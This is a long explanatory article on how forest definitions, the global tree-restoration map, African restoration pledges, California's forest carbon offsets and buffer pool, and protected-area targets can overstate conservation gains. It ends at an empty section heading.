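One of the United Nations' indicators for its Sustainable Development Goals is total forest area as a share of all land. According to the FAO, another indicator, on sustainable forest management, has five parts, each with a green, amber or red light for regional and global progress. If a whole region followed the invented country's first path, the light for change in forest area would be amber, meaning stable. A separate measure of the living material in trees might show the loss, if the plantations held less of it than the natural forest had. But the light for forest under long-term management plans could turn green, since timber companies usually have such plans. The United Nations also aims to expand the world's forest area by 3% by 2030, and plantations count towards both that target and the Bonn Challenge.

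The European Union's deforestation regulation applies to each plot of land separately, so planting trees elsewhere can't compensate for clearing. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood, and products made from them. Companies must show that the land a product came from was not converted from forest to farming after 31 December 2020. The regulation uses the FAO's thresholds for defining forest but classes rubber as a farm crop, so replacing forest with rubber counts as deforestation.

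Wood must pass a second test, for forest degradation. As Bourgoin and colleagues explain, wood fails if harvesting it involved converting primary or naturally regenerating forest into plantation forest, or primary forest into any kind of planted forest. The test closes the gap in the FAO's definition, but only for wood sold in or exported from the EU. The regulation is due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to most smaller ones from 30 June 2027 (Mercer, 2026, *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*).

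Some companies have voluntarily promised to keep deforestation out of their supply chains. The Accountability Framework's *Forest* (2022), part of a guide to such promises, includes plantations in its definition of forest but tells companies to focus on preventing the conversion of natural forest.

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a fund Brazil launched in November 2025, is meant to pay tropical countries each year for every hectare of forest still standing, with large deductions for each hectare lost. Because the deductions are based on gross loss, a country would gain little by clearing one forest and planting another. The fund's protection for natural forest therefore depends on whether its monitors count a hectare as lost when a plantation replaces it.

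## Why were savannas and grasslands mapped for tree planting?

A savanna is grassland with scattered trees, and many savannas have enough trees to pass the FAO's forest threshold of 10% canopy cover. A planner who classes such land as forest may conclude that it has lost most of its trees and needs new ones. Ecologists have argued that this mistake affects both a famous global map and a large African restoration programme.

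### How fire and grazing keep land open

A place can be warm and wet enough for trees and still have few of them. In much of the tropics, grass grows tall in the wet season and burns in the dry season. The fire kills young trees or burns them back to the ground, while the grass soon resprouts from its roots. Elephants, antelope and other large herbivores eat or break many of the saplings that survive. The few trees that grow tall enough to escape the flames cast too little shade to suppress the grass, so the land burns again. Nearby, in the same climate, a closed forest can persist because its shade keeps out the grass that would carry a fire.

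*The trouble with trees*, a paper quoted by Lang (2020), argues that Africa's savannas and grasslands existed alongside forests for millions of years before people began felling trees. Low tree cover is therefore not evidence of deforestation, even where the climate could support a forest.

Researchers disagree about how much land fire keeps open. A 2005 simulation by William Bond and colleagues found that fire reduced the world's tree cover and the carbon in its vegetation by 50%. When another team repeated the experiment with seven models, the reduction was only 10%, according to the University of Reading. The estimate was lower mainly because the newer simulations included farming and other land uses, which already reduce fire. The effect was still largest in fire-prone regions such as savannas.

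A more recent study of Africa concluded that few places have a climate that could support either savanna or forest, which would mean that fire has little effect on where savannas occur. Aleman (2023) replies that the study relied on records that are unsuitable for mapping ecosystems because they were compiled to show which plant species grow in each one. Even if the study is right and climate keeps most savannas open, those savannas are not cleared forests.

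### A map of where trees could grow

In July 2019 Bastin, Finegold and colleagues, in *The global tree restoration potential*, estimated how much tree cover the world would have without people. Four of the eight authors worked in ecologist Thomas Crowther's laboratory at ETH Zurich, and three worked at the FAO. The team used protected areas as examples of land that people had barely altered.

The researchers began with 78,774 measurements of tree cover that people had made from images of protected areas around the world. They matched these with ten sets of soil and climate data and trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. In tests on data left out of the training, the model explained about 71% of the variation in tree cover. The researchers then used it to predict tree cover for all the world's land.

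The model predicted that the land could support 4.4 billion hectares of canopy. Existing trees account for 2.8 billion, which leaves 1.6 billion. After removing cropland and towns, the researchers had 0.9 billion hectares of possible new canopy. Canopy is the area directly beneath the trees' crowns, so a hectare with 50% tree cover counts as half a hectare. They multiplied the new canopy by the average carbon stored in each broad type of vegetation and concluded that it could hold 205 billion tonnes of carbon once the trees matured.

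The ten datasets covered soil and climate but not fire or grazing animals. Suppose two protected savannas have identical soil and climate. One burns every other year and has 10% tree cover, while the other rarely burns and has 50%. A model given only their soil and climate would predict about 30% for both, so the first would appear to have room for more trees even though nobody had ever cut any down.

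Bastin and colleagues acknowledged that some protected areas have unusually high tree cover because they seldom burn. They also warned that restoration must not destroy natural grasslands. But they did not subtract natural grasslands or pastures from the 0.9 billion hectares.

The publicity for the study had fewer caveats. The university's press release read "How trees could save the climate", and in a video Bastin said of planting trees, "you can do that everywhere", according to Lang's *The claim that global tree restoration is our most effective climate change solution* (2019). The study prompted a World Economic Forum campaign to plant a trillion trees, according to Calma's *A Big Tech-backed campaign to plant trees might have taken a wrong turn*.

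### Would the trees store 205 billion tonnes?

That October, the journal *Science* published several critical responses. The one most concerned with grasslands came from Veldman (2019) and 45 co-authors, who argued that the carbon estimate was about five times too large. That would leave roughly 41 billion tonnes. They gave three reasons:

- **Soil.** The estimate overstated the gain in soil carbon by a factor of two. Soil under grass already holds carbon, so planting trees adds only the difference between what forest soil and grassland soil hold.
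- **Reflected sunlight.** The map included cold regions where new trees would warm the climate. Snow on open ground reflects most of the sunlight that hits it, while a dark canopy absorbs much of it. The share of sunlight that a surface reflects is its albedo. Russia and Canada alone had 229 million hectares of the proposed canopy, about a quarter of the total.
- **Savannas and grasslands.** The map relied heavily on land that fire and large herbivores had kept open for millions of years. Veldman and colleagues did not accept that planting trees there was restoration. They noted that restoring a savanna more often requires cutting trees and setting controlled fires.

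The soil correction can explain only part of the reduction. Even if all 205 billion tonnes were soil carbon, halving it would leave about 103 billion. The other two corrections would have to remove at least 60% of what remained to bring the total down to 41 billion.

In another response, Simon Lewis and colleagues objected that Bastin and colleagues had assumed twice as much carbon per hectare as earlier studies. Bastin's team replied that those studies defined forest differently. This may explain much of the gap, since the estimate is 228 tonnes per hectare of canopy but only about 117 tonnes per hectare when the same carbon is spread over all the land that could support forest. In the model, that land covers 1.7 to 1.8 billion hectares, excluding farms, towns and existing forest.

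The claim that attracted the most attention was that the trees could capture two thirds of the carbon people had emitted. The researchers had compared their 205 billion tonnes with 300 billion tonnes, but the 300 billion is only the carbon from human activity that remains in the air. By their own figures, about 45% of emissions stay there, so people have emitted about 670 billion tonnes. The trees would hold less than a third of that. Skidmore and colleagues (2019) likewise calculated that absorbing humanity's emissions would take at least three times as much land.

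Trees also take a long time to store carbon. Crowther told *The Economist* that capturing the full amount would take more than 200 years, and that reaching even 10% of it would be amazing. In *Can trees solve the climate crisis*, Sterman and Kapmeier (2020) simulated a programme that began planting 900 million hectares in 2020. In their simulation, the trees had removed 348 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (about 95 billion tonnes of carbon) by 2100 and lowered the global temperature by a tenth of a degree.

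### What Bastin and colleagues corrected

In *Response to Comments on "The global tree restoration potential"* (2019), Bastin and colleagues maintained that their original estimates were accurate. They agreed that new trees could warm some regions by darkening the surface, but said calculating this was beyond their study's scope. On savannas, they replied that they had mapped where trees "can" exist and had taken no position on where anyone "should" plant them.

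That is a fair description of the model, but they had called the result "restoration potential". The word "restoration" implies that the land once had the trees and lost them, which a model of soil and climate can't show.

They did change the abstract's description of tree restoration from "our most effective climate change solution to date" to "one of the most effective carbon drawdown solutions to date". In May 2020 they went further and published a formal correction, *Erratum for the Report*. Legal Planet's *Trees Will Not Solve Climate Change* (2020) quotes their admission that the original claim "was incorrect". They explained that they knew of no other way to remove as much carbon from the air, but did not mean that planting trees mattered more than cutting emissions or conserving existing ecosystems.

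They also admitted that their text "may have given the impression" that trees could capture two thirds of all emissions to date. Legal Planet notes that the press release made exactly this claim twice. The corrected abstract still gives the figure of 205 billion tonnes.

### Africa's restoration pledges

The African Forest Landscape Restoration Initiative (AFR100), an offshoot of the Bonn Challenge, aims to restore 100 million hectares of African land by 2030. The African Union Development Agency, the World Resources Institute (WRI), the World Bank and Germany's development ministry launched it in 2015. Bastin's map came out four years later, so it can't have inspired the initiative.

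An older map may have contributed. *Afforestation efforts threat to savannas and grasslands*, an opinion article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, argues that a public atlas of restoration opportunities wrongly shows savannas and grasslands as degraded forest. WRI maintains such an atlas and uses the 10% threshold to define forest. Governments also have a financial reason to favour trees. The ecologist Kate Parr told the Gambian newspaper The Point that many receive funding for reforestation.

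In *Conflation of reforestation with restoration is widespread*, Parr, te Beest and Stevens (2024) examined AFR100's pledges and the projects under way in its member countries. Countries had pledged 133.6 million hectares, a third more than the initiative's target. According to Calma's account of the study, around half of that area is savanna or grassland. The University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute describes the threatened area as the size of France. Parr and Stevens had also signed Veldman's response to Bastin.

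Eighteen countries had pledged to restore more land than would naturally be forest within their borders. Eight of them, including Chad, Mali and Namibia, naturally have no forest cover, yet they accounted for 25.9 million hectares. A summary by the Nature-based Solutions Initiative puts all the non-forest land in the pledges at 25.0 million hectares. That total is hard to reconcile with "around half" and may be a misreading of the figure for those eight countries.

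AFR100 told Calma that the study was "riddled with a lot of inaccuracies". It said that the Gambia, one of the eight countries, was not a member and was too small to pledge the 4 million hectares attributed to it. The Gambia is clearly too small, since it covers only about 1.1 million hectares. Removing the Gambia lowers the total for these countries to 21.9 million hectares, which doesn't change the overall result much.

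AFR100's main objection is that restoration doesn't always mean reforestation. Its principles rule out converting native grasslands to forest, and countries can count other kinds of restoration toward their pledges. WRI's Sean Dewitt said the "vast majority" of the projects are agroforestry on existing cropland, meant to improve the soil and retain water. Dewitt and the head of AFR100's secretariat published a reply accusing the researchers of "multiple problematic assumptions", and Mansourian and colleagues published another alleging factual errors, according to SIWI's *Restoring degraded mosaic landscapes to support ecosystem services*.

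If a country pledges to restore more land than could naturally be forest, some of that land must be open, but the country might restore it without planting trees, by managing grazing or controlling erosion. The pledged hectares therefore show how much savanna could be at risk, not how much anyone has planted or plans to plant.

The researchers also compared the locations of actual projects, taken from a database run by Mongabay, with maps of natural vegetation, and found that 52% of the tree-planting projects were in savannas. This is better evidence that planters are working on the wrong land, but a count of projects doesn't measure how many hectares they planted or how many trees survived. It's also impossible to tell from a map of natural vegetation whether the trees stand on intact grassland or on a field ploughed decades ago.

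Parr accepts that agroforestry has social and economic benefits but denies that adding trees to naturally open land restores an ecosystem. She notes that nearly 60% of the agroforestry projects use non-native species. If a government reports an old field planted with trees as restored land, its total restored area rises even though no savanna has recovered.

### What a carbon map leaves out

Even an accurate estimate of the carbon would omit other effects of planting trees on grassland. Many grassland plants need full sun and die in the shade of a closed canopy, so the animals that depend on them lose their food. Parr told Calma that the Serengeti's lions, wildebeest and zebras need open land.

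Trees also tend to use more water than grass because they have deeper roots and often keep their leaves longer, so less rain reaches streams and wells. Adding trees to savannas can reduce the supply of drinking water and interfere with cattle ranching, as Parr said in Mongabay's *To benefit biodiversity, climate, restoring lost forests works best* (2025). How much water a project uses up depends on the trees, the rainfall and what grew there before, so mapmakers can't apply a single correction everywhere.

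The effect on fire is harder to predict. Parr told Mongabay that adding trees to savannas can increase the risk of fire. But dense shade suppresses grass, the main fuel in a savanna, so a closed stand of trees may burn less often than the grassland it replaced. Some researchers have proposed suppressing fire in Central Africa's savannas to let trees spread and store carbon.

*Central Africa's mesic savannas should be conserved, not afforested* opposes that proposal. It argues that these relatively wet savannas are ancient and depend on fire, and that suppressing fire would permanently harm their biodiversity while probably storing little extra carbon in the long term. The risk to stored carbon also depends on what burns, not just how often. Grass regrows soon after a fire and reabsorbs the carbon it lost, but a fire that kills a stand of trees can release carbon that took decades to build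 up. A project could therefore have fewer fires and still lose most of the carbon it was meant to store.

### The revised maps

In *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation* (2025), Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues, including Veldman, reviewed 89 earlier maps and produced new ones designed to meet the common criticisms. They found at most 195 million hectares available for reforestation, 71–92% less than previous estimates. They attribute the difference to more cautious modelling, safeguards, and more recent and detailed data.

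Reforesting all 195 million hectares would provide a climate benefit equivalent to about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2018, which Sterman and Kapmeier put at 52 billion tonnes. The area is well below the Bonn Challenge's target of 350 million hectares, although countries can meet that target partly with agroforestry.

Another 2025 study, published in *Science*, also found a mismatch between pledges and suitable land. Mongabay's *There's far less land available for reforestation than we think, study finds* (2025) reports that countries had pledged 230 million hectares for new forest by 2030, half of it in Africa, where only 4% of the land is suitable. But 4% of Africa is about 120 million hectares, roughly what its countries had pledged. Either those countries plan to plant in the wrong places, or the study found that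 Africa has 4% of the world's suitable land, which would make the shortfall far greater.

The amount of available land also depends on what people want from it. Fesenmyer and colleagues mapped eight scenarios with different aims, such as providing ecosystem services, avoiding social conflict and meeting government commitments. When they included only land with legal protection, the total fell to 6 million hectares. Few places met several aims at once, so a government that chooses land for one purpose can't assume it will serve the others.

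## Did California's forest offsets store the carbon they were credited for?

Most forest credits in California's climate programme reward landowners for carbon in trees that were already standing when the landowners joined. The programme caps emissions from the large companies that produce about 80% of the state's total. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the programme, issues fewer allowances over time. Companies can replace some allowances with offset credits, which landowners and others earn by storing carbon or cutting emissions outside the cap.

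From 2026 to 2030, a company can cover up to 6% of its emissions with offset credits, according to CARB's *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021). A refinery that emits 100,000 tonnes could hand in 94,000 allowances and 6,000 credits. Those credits offset the remaining 6,000 tonnes only if forests hold 6,000 tonnes that would otherwise be in the air.

By October 2021, CARB had issued more than 228 million credits, over 187 million of them to forest projects in 29 states, from Alaska to Maine.

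### How a standing forest earns credits

The vast majority of the forest projects don't plant anything. Their owners promise "improved forest management", which means keeping more carbon in an existing forest, for example by waiting longer between harvests. They receive most of their credits at the start, under a simple formula:

upfront credits = initial carbon − baseline

The initial carbon is the amount surveyors find in the forest. The baseline is the average amount the forest would hold over the next 100 years without the project. The developer estimates it with a model of tree growth and logging. Developers have a reason to model heavy logging, since a lower baseline brings more credits. CARB therefore doesn't let the baseline fall below "common practice", the average carbon in forests of the same broad type across the region.

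Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* that about 90% of projects reported a baseline within 5% of the floor, so in practice the floor determines the payment.

A hypothetical stand holds 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre in a region where the average is 100. The owner submits a baseline of 100 and receives 50 credits per acre. But the region includes both dry woodland and wet forest, and stands with the same tree species average 140 tonnes. Only 10 of the 50 credited tonnes exceed what similar forests hold. The other 40 are due to the stand's location rather than its management.

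Even the 10 tonnes might not be additional, because the owner may never have planned to log them. But if the owner would have logged the stand until it averaged 100 tonnes, all 50 credits are sound. Comparing the stand with similar forests makes the baseline more realistic but doesn't show what this owner would have done.

### Thirty million excess credits

Badgley and colleagues checked the regional averages against the forests that had enrolled. They used public project documents to compile the tree species in 65 projects. These projects had received 102 million upfront credits, about half of all offset credits California had issued.

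The researchers then used the US Forest Service's national inventory, the same survey of sample plots that CARB uses. For each project, they calculated a new common practice from plots in the region with a similar mix of species. They put this number into the programme's formula and compared the result with the credits the project had received.

Most projects had received too many credits, though some had received too few. The journal version, *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, estimated the net excess at 30.0 million credits, or 29.4% of those analysed (90% interval 20.1–37.8%). The excess credits were worth about $410 million at the prices of the time.

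The forest in one northern California project is mostly tanoak, which averages 192 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, and Douglas fir, which averages 123. The regional average it was compared with also included ponderosa pine, which grows in drier places and averages only 60. By one estimate, about half of the project's credits were excess.

In the most extreme case, a New Mexico forest made up mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine was enrolled as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which the rules then set common practice at zero. It earned 4.4 million upfront credits, although it held less carbon than the average for similar forests.

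### Favourable land and dishonest owners

The projects also cluster where ordinary forests exceed the regional carbon averages by the most. The Southern Cascades region combines a wet strip in the west with two drier areas inland. An ordinary forest in the wet strip holds roughly 30 tonnes per acre more than the regional average, so it qualifies for credits before its owner changes anything. Almost all of the region's projects are in that strip.

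Economists call it adverse selection when the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those for whom its terms are too generous. A developer can search for wet forests in regions with dry averages without lying or breaking the rules, and an owner can benefit without knowing the average is misleading. Badgley and colleagues think some developers probably exploited the rules on purpose, but their estimate doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

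The formula would produce excess credits even if nobody searched for favourable land. Suppose two forests hold 130 and 70 tonnes per acre, their average is 100, and neither owner plans to change anything. The first owner can earn 30 credits per acre, while the second earns none and isn't charged for the 30-tonne shortfall. The program would then have issued credits without adding any carbon to the region's forests. Punishing dishonest developers wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from comparing forests that differ for natural reasons.

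### The regulator's reply

CARB replied that the study had examined only one part of the rules. Developers must also account for laws, logging costs and timber prices when they set a baseline, and independent verifiers check their work. But if about 90% of baselines ended up at or near the floor, these requirements rarely raised them much above it.

CARB also objected that the new averages rely on fewer plots and that their uncertainty is unknown. The study reports uncertainty, and the whole interval for over-crediting across the programme lies well above zero. The objection is stronger for individual projects. For one forest in Alaska, where the inventory has few plots, the interval runs from 8% too few credits to 37% too many.

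CARB's broadest point was that the study compares the programme with an alternative method and doesn't evaluate the programme itself. That is fair, since the researchers did not estimate what each owner would have done without credits. Some owners might have logged their forests to the regional average or below, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them would have. Something close to that would have to be true for the study's critics to defend the credits as issued.

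CARB added that California doesn't subtract offsets when it measures progress toward its climate targets. The state counts the emissions from its own smokestacks and exhaust pipes, so bad credits don't distort its emissions figures. They can still allow companies to emit more, however.

Later research by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group that supports carbon markets, also found that many credits in the Southern Cascades were not warranted, according to EDF's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market*. Its scientists used the same forest inventory but a method that tied the mix of species more closely to geography and climate. The research covers only the region where the problem is clearest, so it can't confirm the 29.4% figure for the whole programme.

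### Did owners change how they managed their forests?

A more direct test is whether owners logged less after enrolling. In *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits of California forest carbon offset projects* (2022), Coffield and colleagues used satellite data to compare 37 credited forests with similar land outside the programme and found no sign that the credited forests were gaining extra carbon. In *Little evidence of management change in California's forest offset program* (2023), Stapp, Nolte and colleagues also used satellite records and found little sign that owners had changed how they managed their forests.

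These results are more troubling for the programme than an inaccurate average, because they suggest that even correctly calculated credits may have made little difference to the forests. But the programme is young and its commitments last a century. Satellite data cannot yet distinguish an owner who would have logged in 2040 from one who would never have logged.

### How the buffer pool works

California also requires projects to maintain their credited carbon for 100 years. To insure against reversals, such as losses to wildfire, each project puts some of its credits into a shared buffer pool. When a forest loses carbon through no fault of its owner, CARB cancels one credit from the pool for each tonne lost, up to the number of credits the project received.

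*California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022) lists how much projects contribute to the pool for each kind of risk and the share of the pool that came from each by January 2022.

| Risk | Share of a project's credits | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% | 19% |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 18% |
| Other natural disasters, such as storms and floods | 3% | 18% |
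| Financial and management risks, such as bankruptcy | 1–9% | 44% |

CARB can use any credit in the pool to cover any unintentional loss. But the contributions are sufficient only if, on average, no more than about 4% of credited carbon burns in a century. The rates also don't vary by location, so a project in rainy upstate New York contributes at the same wildfire rates as one in the dry West. The study found no published analysis that justifies any of the percentages.

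Klamath East, a project in southern Oregon, received 1.14 million credits and put 0.21 million of them into the pool. After the Bootleg Fire of 2021 destroyed much of the forest, CARB ended the project and cancelled 1.14 million credits from the pool. Other projects' contributions therefore had to cover the remaining 0.93 million, which is more than four projects of the same size would contribute in total.

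### A century of fire insurance, spent in a decade

The 2022 study estimated how much wildfires had already depleted the pool. Its researchers overlaid fire maps on project maps and found six projects that had burned. CARB had verified the losses in two. For the other four, they combined project records with satellite-based estimates of how many trees had died. Where no such estimates existed, they used data from similar earlier fires.

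In less than ten years, the programme lost an estimated 5.7–6.8 million credits to wildfire, or 95–114% of what projects had contributed to cover wildfire losses over a hundred years.

The study also examined sudden oak death, a disease that kills tanoak. Twenty projects held 14.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in living tanoaks. If the disease killed half of the tanoak in the cooler forests alone, the losses would use up 82% of the contributions for all diseases and insects. If it killed 80% of the tanoak in all 20 projects, they would use up 159%. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they show how the programme's two weaknesses can combine, since tanoak's high carbon content also helped some projects earn excess credits.

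CARB argues in its defence that new projects keep adding credits to the pool, and that a fire in one region won't burn forests in another. But each new project also adds carbon that the pool must insure, and the six burned projects were all in California, Oregon and Washington, where drought and heat can affect many forests in the same summer.

The wildfire estimate soon proved too low. By November 2023, the Colville project in Washington had reported losses of over 5.5 million tonnes. Badgley (2023) calculated in *Nearly a third of California’s forest offset buffer pool has gone up in smoke* that this brought total wildfire losses to nearly 11 million credits, about a third of all the credits projects had ever put into the buffer pool.

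That total includes a loss that CARB had not yet made public. In September 2020 the Lionshead Fire burned through the Warm Springs project in Oregon. CarbonPlan (2023), a nonprofit that studies climate programmes and employs Badgley, put the likely loss at about 2.68 million credits. Project owners have 23 months to submit a verified estimate of the remaining carbon. CARB and the registry that handles the project's documents said the project had reported properly and that the information was unavailable for technical reasons.

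*California’s forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025) reported that the figures were still not public five years after the fire. CARB's stated balance of 28.3 million credits left out the loss, which would have lowered the balance by about 10%. In March 2026, *Tribe formally pulls California-registered forest carbon offset project destroyed by wildfire* (Carbon Pulse) reported that tribal leaders had ended a burned project, probably Warm Springs.

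Owners can also enrol burned land again. CARB's rules normally bar land from joining twice but make an exception when an unintentional loss ended the first project. *Think twice before resurrecting burned offset projects* (Badgley, 2024) reports that the owner of Klamath East listed 87% of its land as four new projects about a month after CARB approved the end of the original project in 2024. CARB had not approved the new projects when Badgley wrote.

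This wouldn't count the same carbon twice, because credits from other forests had replaced the credits for the trees that burned. But the owner kept the money from the first credits, about $14 million at average prices, and could earn more. An owner who loses trees to lightning has some claim to try again, but the pool would be insuring land that has already burned at the same rates as before.

By 23 July 2026, a fire had burned more than half of the Opal Mountain project in central Oregon, and another was burning in Colville. In *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, Badgley (2026) expected the Opal Mountain fire to remove over 500,000 credits from the pool, about 2% of what remained, and the Colville fire to remove at least as many.

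Fires also threaten credited forests outside the California programme. Rimba Raya, a peatland project in Borneo that has generated 33.6 million credits for preventing oil palm plantations, began burning in August 2026. *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned* (Badgley, 2026) reports that fire has since spread across more than a quarter of the project's area. The burned area alone doesn't show how much credited carbon escaped, particularly where much of that carbon is in the peat.

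### How large would the pool need to be?

We can't tell from past fires whether the pool will last a century, because the climate is changing. *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (Wu, Badgley and colleagues, 2026) maps the risk of losing stored carbon across the contiguous United States over 100 years, using forest inventory plots, satellite data, disturbance models and machine learning. It compares risks based on historical conditions with risks that include climate change.

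The share of the country that the model projects will lose carbon to wildfire rose from 10% to 33%, while the shares for drought and insects each rose by only two percentage points, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change*. In broad areas of Idaho, southern California, Arizona and New Mexico, the chance of losing carbon to wildfire within the century is at least 80%.

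Wu and colleagues conclude that California's pool is too small by an average factor of 6.3. Their estimates range from 2.2 to 8.0, depending on the future climate, the severity of disturbances and which carbon stores they count.

Projects now contribute 8–10% of their credits for natural risks. If that share had to rise by a factor of 6.3, it would reach 50–63%, and many owners might decide that the remaining credits weren't worth selling. The factor is an average, however, and it varies widely between places. William Anderegg, the study's senior author, sees the variation as good news because programmes could direct new projects to forests that are likely to survive.

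Four of the researchers, including Badgley and Anderegg, also worked on the 2021 study of over-crediting. Much of the evidence against the programme therefore comes from overlapping teams, which makes EDF's separate result more valuable. The evidence on wildfire losses depends less on these researchers, since the figures for several of the largest losses come from CARB or the projects' own documents.

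### Does over-crediting happen elsewhere?

Over-crediting also occurs in schemes with different rules. Avoided-deforestation projects earn credits for forest that they claim people would otherwise have cleared. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 such projects in six countries with similar unprotected areas. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Verra, which certified the projects, disputes the choice of comparison areas. Australia gives credits for native forest that regrows when landowners change how they manage grazing and clearing. *Australian human-induced native forest regeneration carbon offset projects have limited impact* (Macintosh, Butler and colleagues, 2024) analysed 182 of these projects. Tree cover in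 the credited areas had largely risen and fallen with tree cover on neighbouring land, which suggests that rainfall mattered more than anything the owners did. Australia's regulator rejects this conclusion. In both schemes, as in California's, sellers earn more when the baseline is too pessimistic.

### Where reform stands

CARB last updated its forest rules in 2015. In 2021 it expected to revise them after finishing its 2022 climate plan, but it has not done so. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 840 in September 2025. It requires CARB to report to the legislature on offsets by 31 December 2026 and to update all its offset protocols to reflect the best available science by 1 January 2029 (California *Health and Safety Code section 38562.3*, 2025). CARB must then review them by 2034 and every five years after that. The law doesn't specify how to calculate a baseline or how large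 the buffer pool should be. One option is to update baselines regularly based on similar land outside the programme.

The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports forest credits, argues in *California reauthorizes cap and invest program providing market certainty for clean investments* (2025) that high-quality credits are possible under the current rules but that California needs to raise its standards.

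The Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group that criticised the over-crediting study in 2021, has since raised its own concerns. In *Improving CARB Offset Protocols*, Mason (2026) warns on its behalf that fire, drought and pests are depleting the pool faster than its designers expected. He adds that managing land only to maximise carbon harms its ecological health and resilience to fire. The Trust proposes a second kind of credit, under which the state would choose the land and pay owners to accept permanent legal limits on its use. These limits would bind future owners but wouldn't prevent fires, and the credits would still need a baseline.

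Under a companion law, Assembly Bill 1207, CARB must remove one allowance from the following year's supply for each offset credit a polluter uses (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Overview of New Updates to Cap And Invest*, 2026). CARB (2026) adopted the necessary amendments in May, to take effect on 1 September. If a refinery uses 6,000 worthless credits, it can still emit 6,000 extra tonnes, but companies will have 6,000 fewer allowances the next year. In principle, bad credits then no longer raise total emissions under the cap, even if the forest rules stay the same. The change doesn't apply to credits that polluters have already used. By the end of 2021, these came to nearly 159 million offset credits of all kinds in the linked carbon markets of California and Québec.

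## Do targets for protected area protect the places under threat?

A reserve, like a forest carbon credit, achieves little on land that nobody was going to clear. Governments have agreed on two successive global targets for protecting land and sea. Under both, reserves are supposed to be well placed and well run, but the percentage of area protected is much easier to count than anything else in the targets.

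### From 17% to 30%

Aichi Target 11 was to protect 17% of land and 10% of coastal and marine areas by 2020, especially areas "of particular importance for biodiversity". The protected networks were meant to be "ecologically representative", well connected, and managed effectively and fairly. By 2018, formal protection covered 14.9% of land and 7.3% of the ocean, according to National Geographic (2019). By then, fourteen conservation organisations were calling for 30% by 2030, which most of them saw as a step towards protecting half the planet by 2050.

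Countries adopted the 30% goal in December 2022 as Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a set of 23 targets for 2030. The goal applies separately to land and sea and keeps the earlier emphasis on important and representative areas. It also requires that the 30% be "effectively conserved and managed" and "equitably governed" (Klimmek, 2026).

In August 2026, protected and conserved areas covered 18.45% of land and inland waters and 10.03% of the ocean, according to the official database (Protected Planet, *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, 2026). Ocean coverage had passed 10% only that April, six years after the original deadline, and would have to triple by 2030 to meet the target.

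The parties to the biodiversity convention reviewed their progress at the COP17 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. They concluded that the 2030 targets "will not be achieved" unless countries rapidly increase their efforts, as Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports. They responded with the Yerevan Pathway, which focuses on meeting the existing targets and adds no new ones, according to Xinhua's *Yerevan Pathway charts course for biodiversity action, but challenges remain* (2026).

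The assessment prepared for the conference found that countries were still expanding their reserves, but their national targets were "less well aligned with qualitative aspects of Target 3". According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review* (2026), few countries monitored whether reserves were fairly governed or connected to the land around them. But the extent of protected areas was among the four main indicators that countries reported most often. The assessment could not yet detect any change in biodiversity resulting from the framework.

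### High, steep and far from roads

Conservationists have long suspected that governments mostly protect "rock and ice". *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) tested this in the 147 countries with at least 100 square kilometres of reserves. It divided each country into one-kilometre squares and used a regression to find which features of a square predicted whether it was in a reserve. If reserves were representative of their country, none of the features would have predicted this.

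| Feature of the land | Countries where reserves tend to have more of it | Countries where reserves tend to have less |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Slope | 107 | 25 |
| Distance from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Elevation | 88 | 52 |
| Unsuitability for farming | 76 | 56 |
| Number of species | 50 | 80 |

The table leaves out countries where a feature had no statistically significant effect. The small difference for farming could be due to chance, but the others probably aren't. Joppa and Pfaff also combined the features into a single estimate of how likely a government was to protect each square. In the median country, this estimate was three times as high for protected squares as for unprotected ones.

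The strictest reserves were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than reserves that allow more human use. A likely reason is that land of little commercial value is cheap to protect and few people object. One exception is the National Wildlife Refuge System in the United States, which was designed around breeding birds and whose refuges tend to be on low, productive land.

Venter, Magrach and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations*, compared reserves from before 2004 with those created between 2004 and 2014. Neither group was concentrated in places with many threatened vertebrates, and both appeared to be sited away from land suitable for farming. The newer reserves covered 85 threatened vertebrate species that had not been in any reserve before. An expansion designed to cover such species could have reached 3,086 of them with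 the same area, or 2,553 at the same cost. Governments could fall far short of such a plan and still cover many more than 85 species, although coverage doesn't guarantee a species' survival.

The bias also exists at sea. *Quantifying biases in marine-protected-area placement relative to abatable threats* (Kuempel, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divided the world's coastal waters into 232 ecological regions and ranked them by threats that a well-run reserve could stop, mainly fishing. In 2013, only 21% of the protected area in national waters was in the more threatened half of the regions, 59% less than if governments had placed reserves at random. For the strictest reserves, the less threatened half had 6.3 times as much protected area as the other half. The regions are large, though, so a reserve in a less threatened region may still protect a heavily fished reef.

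### How much clearing do reserves prevent?

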